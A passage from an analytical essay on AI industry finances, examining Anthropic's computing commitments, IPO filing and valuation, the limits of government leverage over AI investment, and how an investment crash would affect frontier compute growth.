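Anthropic's plans depend on confidence much more than its current operations do. Rijo puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly seven times the $131 billion it had in cash. About half falls due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the October rate of $81 billion a year until then, the company would take in roughly $340 billion, about $110 billion less than the payments due. Its cash would cover the gap but leave very little for salaries and other expenses. The company can therefore survive a few years of slow growth, but it can't carry out its plans without rapid growth or new investors.

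Anthropic is now looking for new investors, and on 26 October it applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In June the market research firm PitchBook had asked what the company would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion (Rolfes, *Anthropic*, 2026). That is about 12 times its annualized revenue in October, so the valuation depends heavily on future growth. A disappointing quarter could reduce it sharply even if sales kept rising. So far investors have been patient. When the third-quarter revenue figure came out, prediction market estimates of the company's value fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz.

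### Why governments can't easily use this lever

No government decides how much private investors put into AI. A share sale in the United States cannot go ahead until regulators allow it, but according to the cover of Anthropic's filing, they have neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. Regulators check whether a company has told investors what it should, and leave investors to decide whether to buy.

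The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a government can frighten investors. Anthropic's executives told the court that the blacklisting would make it more expensive to raise money, and some investors contacted the company with concerns. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company's filing lists the conflict with the administration among its risks. Yet three months after the blacklisting, PitchBook was discussing a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, so investors evidently cared more about the company's rapid growth than about the government's hostility.

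An investment crash is also unlikely to come when it would do the most for AI safety. Investors are most likely to leave when models disappoint them, which is when there is least reason to slow development. If AI systems become much more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, investors will probably keep funding them.

### Could the largest companies pay from profits?

Some of the largest developers may hardly need outside investors. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, and Microsoft and Amazon from software, cloud computing and retail. They could keep paying for frontier research after a crash that ruined smaller rivals, and they might buy those rivals' staff and equipment cheaply.

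That is a good reason to expect frontier AI to continue, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep growing as fast as it is now. Profits rarely grow by 84% a year, so companies that increase their capital spending at that rate will eventually have to borrow more or slow down. Even Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. The large companies also depend on the laboratories as customers. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, much of which its suppliers expect to receive as revenue. If Anthropic could not pay, they would have less reason to build more data centres.

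A crash would also leave most of the field's resources in place. Chips would still work after their owners went bankrupt, and the new owners would probably rent them out for less, which could help universities and small developers. Trained staff could move to the surviving companies, and anyone could still use published methods.

Developers would mainly lose growth in computing power. If they had planned to triple their research computing in each of the next two years, the rate OpenAI plans for 2026, and a crash kept it level, they would have a ninth of the computing power they had expected. That would seriously delay any work that needs larger training runs, though researchers could still find ways to use their existing chips more efficiently. A slump of five years or more would do greater damage, because the existing chips would wear out or become too expensive to run, and many staff would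 have found other careers.
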